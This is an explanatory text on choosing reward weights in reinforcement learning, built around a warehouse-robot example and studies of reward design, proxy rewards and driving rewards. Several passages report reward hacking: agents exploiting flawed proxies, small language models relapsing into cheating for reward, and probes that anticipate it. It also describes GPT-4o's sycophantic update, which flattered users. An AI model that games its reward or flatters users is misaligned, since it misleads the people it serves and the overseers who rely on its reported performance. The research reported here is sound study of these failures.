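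Vamplew and colleagues counter that methods for vectors are more general than methods for scalars, since a scalar is just a vector with one entry. Besides describing the limits of weighted sums, they point out that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when its goals change. They add that a scalar cannot represent some utilities, such as a strict order of priority in which speed matters only when comparing equally gentle robots.

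Deep Sea Treasure partly supports both sides. A designer can easily write a scalar reward for the route to the treasure of 50 by giving 10 for that treasure, nothing for the others, and −0.1 for each step. The best policy then goes straight there, for a total reward of 8.6. A scalar reward is enough to produce this behaviour, as Silver and his co-authors would expect, but this reward isn't a weighted sum of treasure and time. The designer also has to know in advance that the treasure of 50 is the right one, which is what trying different weightings was supposed to reveal.

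The objection about strict priorities matters less for a robot with five policies. An owner who puts gentleness first wants P5, and any delivery weight below 0.2 selects it. With finitely many policies, a sufficiently lopsided weighting always selects the policy that a strict priority would. But the designer may not know how lopsided the weighting has to be, and no single weighting is lopsided enough for every problem.

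*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* takes neither side. Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, but note that each additional goal breaks at least one of the five conditions in their theorem. A strict priority breaks the condition that, of three options, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The theorem assumes this condition without justifying it, so people who find a strict priority reasonable can reject the condition.

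Silver and his co-authors included attitudes to risk among the things a scalar can represent, but these are a partial exception. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1, which is better for anyone who subtracts more than two points from the average per unit of variance. That policy requires the agent to remember the first reward, and no reward based only on the latest step makes it the best policy. Bowling and colleagues say that adding this history to the state solves the problem.

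Their proof also gives an efficient procedure for constructing the reward from preferences that meet the conditions. The procedure requires knowing which gambles over histories the warehouse owner considers exactly equal in value, but the owner can't even say how many deliveries a point of gentleness is worth.

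## Why acceptable behaviour is weak evidence for the weights

The warehouse engineer kept the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 because the resulting robot met the target of 4 for gentleness. P3, P4 and P5 would have met it too, so every delivery weight below 0.8 passes the engineer's test. But only weights between 0.2 and 0.4 produce P4, the best robot for the owner. If an engineer picks a delivery weight at random, it has a 20 per cent chance of being in that range, and passing the test raises that chance to only 25 per cent.

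Even this assumes that training always finds the best policy for the given weights. In practice, the robot's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings, on chance, and on where the engineer tests it. Suppose the engineer had tried the owner's weights of 0.3 and 0.7, but a badly chosen setting had stopped the robot from getting beyond (2, 6). That robot is worth 4.8 to the owner, compared with 5.5 for P2, so the engineer would probably have discarded the weights even though they were correct.

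### Rankings that change with the settings

Booth and colleagues measured how much the apparent quality of a reward depends on the algorithm and its settings. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous time step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The score is the number of time steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

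A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one each for when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The reward (0, 0, 1, 1) matches the score exactly, but agents often learn faster if they are also rewarded for quenching their thirst. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1. After removing combinations that obviously make drinking more attractive than eating, they had 5,196 reward functions.

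They trained ten agents on each of these with a simple algorithm, Q-learning, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. (The learning rate controls how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates.) For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by the total score the agents collected during training. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones about 0.

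| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on 56 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A single reward could also produce very different scores depending on the discount factor. In 1,000 further training runs with each discount factor, the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) led to an average total score of about 94,000 at 0.8 but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

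Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms. Three of them use neural networks and take several minutes per training run, so this comparison covered only 107 reward functions. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth, PPO and A2C.

Chance also affects these results. Over ten trainings each, the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1) averaged 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues ran 30 more, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was real but only about half as large as it first appeared. Chance probably lowers the correlations too, since many of the 5,196 reward functions are nearly alike and ten trainings can't rank them reliably. The totals also cover all of training, so a reward that slowly leads to an excellent policy ranks low. The correlations therefore don't isolate the effect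 of the settings, but a designer who trains one agent per reward can't do so either.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues studied actual reward weights in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024). In Lunar Lander, they combined 100 values of a weight with 100 values of a learning setting and trained ten agents on each combination. The best weight on distance from the landing pad changed a lot with the learning settings, and the best weights on velocity changed less. The best weight on tilting hardly changed and was mostly near zero.

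The same study shows how hard it is to tell whether poor behaviour comes from the reward weights or the learning settings. With default values, a simulated robot arm that wipes dirt off a table scored 101 out of a possible 142. Tuning its seven reward weights by software raised the score only to 108, while tuning the learning settings alone raised it to 132. With the same algorithm on a walking humanoid, however, tuning the weights helped more than tuning the settings.

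### Thirty practitioners and one grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could for the grid task. Participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. They could earn a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best. Food and water moved to new corners at the start of each training run and stayed there until it ended.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly, so the results did not depend on the participant's learning algorithm. A reward was valid in a given layout if this policy scored as well as the best policy for the true score. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. So 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward that failed in some layouts.

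Some participants may never have trained an agent in a difficult layout. If all placements are equally likely, food and water are in opposite corners a third of the time. Someone who tries four rewards, about the average in the study, and trains one agent on each would then have about a one in five chance of never seeing that layout. Testing a robot in an empty warehouse could mislead the engineer in the same way, because the test wouldn't show how the robot behaves around people. Watching an agent also works poorly when success depends on something hard to see, such as contact force, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found on some simulated robot tasks.

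Booth and colleagues also looked for good rewards that participants had tried and discarded. They retrained agents on all the participants' rewards, using three standard algorithms with fixed settings. The analysis covered the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that beat their final choice by at least 20,000 points with one or more algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

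Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, meaning that the participant picks a reward that suits one algorithm and its settings but does badly with others. The figure of 15 out of 22 may be too high, though, because some of the discarded rewards may have won by luck. A lead of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes is only four time steps per episode, and each discarded reward had three chances to achieve it. The averages again came from ten training runs, and the DDQN average in the earlier example fell by more than 90,000 when the runs were repeated.

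### Forgetting that rewards add up

Most participants (83 per cent) chose their reward values by rating how good each state was. This was the most common error, and it was unrelated to algorithms. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 to being both. They considered quenching thirst more important than satisfying hunger, so they gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. These may be sensible ratings of single moments, but an agent maximises the total reward over time. Under this reward, its best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

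To see why, suppose the food is five steps from the water and the agent becomes thirsty ten steps after leaving the water, which is about average. A round trip takes 15 steps:

- walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty, earns 5 × 0.3 = 1.5;
- eating until thirst sets in earns 5 × 1 = 5;
- walking back, hungry and thirsty, earns 5 × (−1) = −5.

The trip earns 1.5 in total, while staying at the water for 15 steps earns 15 × 0.3 = 4.5. The participant meant the 0.3 as a small reward for a state on the way to the goal, but the agent can collect it at every step without ever eating.

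Whether a reward works can also depend on the distance between food and water, which ranges from three to nine steps on the smaller of the study's two grids. Another participant submitted (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1). For this reward, the same calculation gives 8.35 for a trip and 6.5 for staying at the water at three steps, but 5.05 for a trip and 9.5 for staying at nine steps. Booth and colleagues likewise found that the reward was valid for neighbouring corners but not for opposite ones. The participant submitted it despite having pointed out that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned anything like this.

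The warehouse engineer could easily make the same mistake, because a reward of 0.01 points for each second the robot is safely parked looks negligible next to 1 point for a delivery. A robot that stays parked for an hour earns 36 points, while P1 earns only 10 for its ten deliveries.

These results come from one toy task, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. The 30 participants, 29 of them students, had only an hour, and professionals with more time might do better. But the task was unusually easy. Participants knew the true score and could have used it unchanged as the reward, since all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent added something to it.

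A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the four numbers were rewards for states, not weights on separate objectives. The total can be written as a weighted sum of the time spent in each state, but the participants had only one goal, to keep the agent fed, so they never had to decide how much of one good thing to give up for another. The study provides evidence that people misjudge whether a reward matches a known goal, but it didn't test whether they can find the right trade-off.

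### When a more capable agent does worse

A designer can also approve the wrong weights because the agent isn't yet good enough at maximising the reward. Suppose the engineer trains a robot with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and it passes through these stages:

| Stage | Deliveries per hour | Gentleness | Weighted sum | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Later | 5 | 6 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
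| P3 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| P2 | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| P1 | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

A clumsy robot can improve on both objectives at once, so at first, training with even poor weights helps the owner. Once the robot reaches the Pareto front, it can only make more deliveries by being less gentle. From then on, the reward keeps rising while the owner's utility falls. An engineer who stopped training at P3 would think the weights were fine. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often approve a reward after a short trial and then train for longer, which risks taking the robot past that point.

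Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how agents trained on flawed rewards behave as they become more capable. They used four simulated environments: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. In each one they defined a true reward and at least one flawed version, called a *proxy*. They trained agents on the proxy and evaluated them on the true reward. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging the neural networks, by factors of about 100 to 10,000.

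| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
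| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes, gradually |

Only four of the nine proxies had the right objectives but the wrong weights. Larger networks did worse on just one of those, which put too little weight on lane changes. With another, the Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose and then fell with longer training, like the owner's utility in the warehouse example. Leaving out political cost also amounts to giving it the wrong weight, zero, although Pan and colleagues classify it differently.

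The abrupt drops happened because the agents switched to a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, self-driving cars had to join a highway, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. Stopping can raise the average speed. For example, suppose 20 cars all travel at 90 km/h when one of them merges. If that car stops instead and the other 19 travel at 100 km/h, the average rises to 95 km/h, but the passengers in the stopped car never reach their destination.

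Observing the agents earlier might not have revealed the problem. In most cases, Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between proxy and true reward, even when training on the proxy ended up lowering the true reward. They also built detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, with less than a 60 per cent chance of giving a problematic agent a higher warning score than an acceptable one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

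Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed, so we can't use the five failures out of nine to estimate how often real rewards fail. The results for wrong weights are also milder than the overall count suggests. But they show that a weighting can look acceptable with one agent and fail with a more capable one.

### Later work on flawed rewards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as an agent is pushed harder to maximise a proxy. They used many small artificial environments, and their proxies were weighted sums of the true reward and a second, randomly chosen reward. As they increased the pressure step by step, this happened in 19.3 per cent of experiments.

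Their explanation is geometric. If each policy is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid with flat sides. Optimisation first moves the policy through this solid in a direction that usually improves both the proxy and the true reward. When the policy reaches the surface, it has to move along that surface, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. A slightly worse proxy can also lead the policy to a different corner, much as crossing a switching point takes the engineer from P3 to P2.

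The true reward never fell in the other 80.7 per cent of experiments, but those proxies could still have been harmful. If the engineer's robot improved steadily until it reached P3 and stayed there, the owner's utility would never fall, but it would still be 0.5 below the best available.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused the traffic, COVID-19 and diabetes simulations. They started from a base policy for each, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and confirmed that the proxy correlated with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. They then trained new agents to maximise the proxy. The table shows the true reward, where values closer to zero are better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

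| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Proxy plus penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

All three agents trained on the proxy alone did far worse than the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so checking the proxy against ordinary driving won't show a designer how it scores that behaviour. The fourth column shows the best results with an added penalty for entering situations that are rare under the base policy. The penalty prevented the collapse, but it needs a weight of its own. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the weight that gave the highest true reward, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the weight that way. *Repairing Reward Functions with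 Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests another remedy in the same three environments, a correction to the proxy learned from preferences between recorded runs.

In small language models, good behaviour can also be temporary. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that solve tasks legitimately for a while during training, then go back to cheating for the reward. With easier tasks, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately, but Llama-3.2-3B still relapsed. Limiting how many correct solutions could count in each training step made both models relapse sooner. A designer who examined either model while it was solving tasks legitimately would have had no reason to change the reward.

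A model's internals may show warning signs of cheating before its behaviour does. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used a probe to measure how well a model could recognise and exploit gaps between a proxy and the intended task. Even while visible cheating was still rare, the score predicted when cheating would begin and how severe it would become. If this finding holds more widely, examining a model's internals as well as its behaviour could make the sudden failures that worried Pan and colleagues easier to anticipate.

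### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and approved the update.

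OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and acknowledges that their relative weighting shapes the final behaviour. One update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

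Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can still cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 0.15 in favour of flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.05 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.10 with both.

OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like it. No evaluation in the approval process specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no one explicitly flagged in the hands-on tests. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' impressions,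 and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was probably weak evidence for the new weighting because OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests too. A model that has learned to earn good ratings should do well on them even if ratings count for too much in its reward. The warehouse engineer would have the same problem if they checked the weight on deliveries by counting deliveries. OpenAI also said in its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

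OpenAI published this account of its own mistake four days after the withdrawal began, and called its explanation an early assessment. The account gives no weights and no results for a model trained without the new signal, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It is more specific about the launch decision. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the measured results look good. The testers' unease could not have shown OpenAI which signal to reweight, but it was a reason to delay the launch and investigate.

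## Testing a weighting before accepting it

Designers can test the reward itself as well as watch a trained agent. The first two tests below need only pencil and paper, so designers can do them before any training.

### Comparing two imagined drives

A designer can test a weighting by imagining two sequences of events that almost everyone would rank the same way, calculating the total reward for each, and checking that the better one earns more. Knox and colleagues ran this test on published rewards for self-driving cars, comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten publications they studied most closely. In seven of the nine, the drive that ended in a crash earned more. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

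The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, adds 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane, but only 0.00002 points for complete collision damage. A car that covers half of a 1 km route, reaches 60 km/h and crashes in the wrong lane scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points, while a parked car scores 0.

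The crash penalty would have to exceed 501 points to reverse this result, and on a 10 km route it would have to exceed 5,001. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, which would raise the required penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, which the CARLA team probably used, the penalty for a crash 30 seconds into the drive shrinks to 5 per cent of its original value. The penalty would then have to exceed 3,000 points even on the 1 km route.

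The warehouse engineer could have run a similar test before training anything, by asking the owner to compare an hour with ten deliveries and a gentleness of 0 with an hour in which the robot stays parked. The owner's utility is 3 for the rough hour and 7 for the parked one, but weights of 0.7 for deliveries and 0.3 for gentleness give rewards of 7 and 3. Every delivery weight above 0.5 fails this test because it ranks the rough hour higher. A randomly chosen weight that passes has a 40 per cent chance of producing P4, compared with 25 per cent for one that passes the engineer's own test of gentleness.

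Comparing less obvious pairs can reveal subtler flaws. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the share of its route it completes. They compared a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both would earn an average of 0.5 per trip, but the researchers would much rather use the service that cancels.

Software can look for flaws in a reward automatically. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how designers can write a reward's rules as a small state machine and check them together with a model of the vehicle. They can test, for instance, whether other rewards could ever offset the penalty for an unsafe situation. If the software finds a sequence of events that breaks a rule, it returns that sequence as a counterexample, so the designer can correct the reward before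 training starts.

### Working out the acceptable crash rate

Two of the nine driving rewards gave the parked car more than the crash. To test how much risk they allowed, Knox and colleagues added a successful drive and considered a car that succeeds with probability p and crashes with probability 1 − p. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which this car earns as much on average as a parked one. Writing G for the total reward,

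G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

and solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

If the car's real chance of success is higher than p, driving earns more than staying parked.

One of the two rewards was for a car that has to cross a road junction. It subtracts 0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps:

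- a successful crossing earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8;
- a crash halfway across earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1;
- staying put until the time limit of 20 seconds earns −1.

The indifference point is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, so a car that crashed on one attempt in six would earn about as much reward as a parked one. It would complete 5.06 crossings for each crash, plus the half crossing before the crash itself. At about 20 metres per crossing, it would travel only 0.11 km per collision.

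A legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old in the United States crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The seven that favoured the crash over the parked car set no limit on crashes at all. Even under the strictest reward, driving would earn more than parking for a car that crashed about once per kilometre, 2,000 times as often as the teenager. For the junction reward to require driving as safe as the teenager's, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

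The human figures are rough because they cover only crashes reported to the police, and because Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk teenager's rate by multiplying the rate for all drivers of that age by 37. But even a tenfold error would not close a 2,000-fold gap.

Settings other than the weights also affect how much risk is worth taking under the reward. In a harder version of the junction task, the time limit is 60 seconds, so staying put earns −3. If nothing else changes, the indifference point falls to 0.65, and a car that crashed on one attempt in three would do as well as a parked one. Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

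### The case against heavy crash penalties

A designer might object that a penalty of 180,000 would stop the agent from ever learning to drive. Even with the lighter penalty, a beginner that crashes on half its attempts at the junction averages (0.8 − 10.1)/2 = −4.65, which is worse than the −1 for staying put. With the heavier penalty, staying put would be better until the agent crashed less than once in 100,000 attempts, and it can't become that good without practice.

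Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They reply that the designer could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or use the gradually rising collision penalty mentioned earlier. They also point out that a lenient penalty works only for a while. The penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent currently drives, so it would have to grow as the agent improves. This is a good argument for keeping the true reward separate from the one used early in training, but they left it to further work to show that an agent can learn to drive this way.

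Knox and colleagues list eight checks, several of which only require reading the reward carefully. One is to look for terms that reward or penalise how a car drives instead of the results, which the researchers found in 13 of 19 publications. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Designers should also look for missing objectives and double counting, as when a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs. If a trained agent does something undesirable, the designer can calculate what it would have earned without that behaviour. If the total is lower, the reward encourages the behaviour, so more training won't remove it.

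### Comparing a person's ranking with the reward's

Two or three imagined drives can reveal a gross error, but a designer who wants to compare several plausible weightings needs more comparisons. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of recorded or imagined runs, the designer ranks the same runs by total reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

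coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. It equals −1 when the rankings are opposite.

In one driving example, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A risky car that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise earns 9 − 5 = 4 on average. From highest reward to lowest, the order is success, risky car, parked car, crash. A person would probably put the parked car ahead of the risky one. The two rankings then agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

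Suppose the warehouse owner ranks five recorded hours whose scores match those of the five policies. The owner puts P4 first, P3 and P5 level, then P2, then P1. With the engineer's first weights, 0.9 and 0.1, one pair is in the same order, eight are reversed and one is tied only in the owner's ranking, so the coefficient is −0.74. With 0.7 and 0.3, it is −0.44. The second weighting is better, but the engineer could have seen from the negative coefficient that it still reverses most pairs.

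Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient, because the ranking stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that the coefficient doesn't change under a common type of shaping reward, in which each state has a potential Φ and a step from state s to state s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an endless run, the potential added on each step cancels with the one subtracted on the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The returns of runs with the same start therefore all change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

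The coefficient treats every pair as equally important. Twelve runs form 66 pairs, and reversing one pair lowers a perfect score only to 0.97, even if that pair compares the crash with the parked car. Designers should therefore test the most important comparisons separately. The result also depends on which runs the person sees, because similar runs can't show how the reward treats unusual behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ clearly, such as ones from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the food-and-water grid that Booth and colleagues used, results from 12 runs correlated strongly with results from 1,200.

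One study tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose the better of two rewards for the grid. Each participant could see how an expert ranked 12 runs, and worked with three levels of help.

| Help | Better reward chosen | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

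Guessing would have been right half the time, so the practitioners learned little from reading the rewards on their own. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, and real people are less consistent. Producing a ranking also takes time, which the study didn't count.

The agreement score in the 2026 Lunar Lander study was this coefficient, based on a person's judgements of the runs. Participants who saw the score got better landings and reported 30 per cent less mental workload than the others, but they still changed the weights dozens of times. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had software fit the weights to the expert's judgements of 148 pairs of runs. Agents trained with the fitted weights landed on the pad in 70 per cent of runs, about as often as the agents of participants who had seen the score. Agents trained with the game's standard reward landed there every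 time. A reward can thus match a person's choices between recorded runs quite well and still be far from the best one to train on.

### Treating the weights as evidence

Even if a weighting passes these tests, it may fail in a situation that the designer didn't think of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the weights it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, instead of as a definition. They assume that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

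P(written weights | true weights w*) ∝ exp(β w*·V)

Here V is the value vector of the policy that the written weights produce in training, and β represents how well the designer chooses weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights.

In the warehouse, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produce P2. Suppose β is 1 and each of the five policies is equally easy to find. An engineer whose true delivery weight was 0.7 would end up with P2 42 per cent of the time, and one whose true weight was 0.3 would do so 6 per cent of the time. If both were equally likely beforehand, 0.7 is now about seven times as likely as 0.3, but 0.3 is still possible. Writing 0.65 and 0.35 would have led to the same conclusion, because those weights also produce P2.

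Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a robot has to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains no lava, so any weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, and the written weights give no information about it. The test map is 5 per cent lava, and a robot that takes its weights literally may walk straight through it. Their robot instead samples many weightings that fit the evidence and scores each step by the least favourable one, so it avoids lava. This worked reliably when the robot could identify each terrain directly. It worked less well when the written weights applied to the output of a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find weights on its raw sensor readings that explained the same behaviour, and work out how uncertain those weights were. This is harder because the classifier's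 output is not a linear function of the readings.

The method can make a robot too cautious, since one that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. It also requires solving many planning problems, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum and that designers' mistakes are random. In Booth and colleagues' study, however, participants often made the same mistake of rating single states and forgetting that rewards add up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test the method with human designers.

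The warehouse engineer doesn't fit the model either. They stopped at the first robot that met their own target for gentleness, so they would have accepted P2 whatever the owner wanted. Their weights are no evidence of the owner's preferences, so a robot that treated them as evidence would be too confident about what the owner wants.

A designer can check each weight by hand, asking whether a different value would have changed the agent's behaviour in training. For example, if the designer trained a robot in an empty warehouse, the weight on gentleness towards people had no effect. The designer should test that weight with people present, or ask the owner about it, before the robot starts work.

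### Reporting each objective separately

After training an agent, the designer should look at its results on each objective as well as the total. A total of 7.5 could come from P2 under the engineer's weights or P4 under the owner's, but only P2 makes nine deliveries an hour with a gentleness of 4. The owner can judge that result without knowing any weights.

Separate results also help explain individual decisions. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has broken a vase and whose owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot has learned only a single total, it can answer that swerving would have lowered the expected value by 3.451, which explains almost nothing to the owner. With a separate estimate for each objective, it can answer that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5 percentage points.

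The owner can now disagree for two reasons. If they think the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, its predictions need correcting. If they accept the estimate but consider the risk worth taking, perhaps because a bump would annoy the dog without hurting it, the weights are wrong.

Separate figures also let one work out what the weights imply. Suppose the reward subtracts 10 points for a broken vase, and swerving would change only whether the vase breaks and the risk of hitting the dog. If swerving scores 3.451 points worse, the extra 0.5 per cent risk must lower the score by 13.451 points, so the penalty for hitting the dog must be about 2,690 points. The robot would therefore break 269 vases to avoid bumping into the dog once. An owner could easily say whether that is reasonable, but could never have judged the 3.451-point difference.

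Designers still need the total reward to tell bad weights from bad training. If the agent earns a high total but drives badly, the weights are probably at fault. If a policy that drives better would also have earned more, training fell short. Knox and colleagues found that only three of eight driving publications with shaping rewards reported the total, so readers of the other five could not tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor learning.

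### Who should judge

All these tests compare the reward with somebody's judgement, so their results depend on whose judgement the designer uses. Hayes and colleagues argue that tuning weights puts decision power "where it does not belong: with the engineers". An engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir decides how much flood risk to accept in exchange for more irrigation. Farmers downstream and people living on the shore are affected by the result, and Hayes and colleagues think the government should make the decision. They limit this argument to decisions of significant importance, so an engineer wouldn't need permission for every weight on a robot's joint movements.

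Even a few reward weights can imply serious moral choices. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a driving reward that subtracts 10 points for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Taken literally, these penalties make hitting a pedestrian one and a half times as bad as hitting another vehicle and no worse than leaving the road. The team may have chosen these values because they work well in training, and few people would defend them as moral judgements, but they still affect the trade-offs the car learns.

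For some trade-offs, designers can use figures that public bodies have already set. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the effects of a drive in money, so that they can be added without further weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Other effects are harder to express in money. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, time in court or prison, which have no common unit, and late braking may frighten a passenger even when the car was never in danger.

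Where no such figures exist, the designer has to ask people. The expert in the Lunar Lander study judged 148 pairs of clips, which would take about two and a half hours at a minute per pair. Having one representative from each of five groups around a reservoir do the same would take more than 12 hours in total. That is short compared with a ten-day training run, but the groups may not agree. Suppose two people disagree about 30 per cent of the pairs, and neither they nor the reward rank any pair as tied. The reward's coefficient then can't average more than 0.7 across both people, because the reward can match only one of them on each disputed pair. Muslimani and colleagues leave the problem of reconciling several experts to future work.

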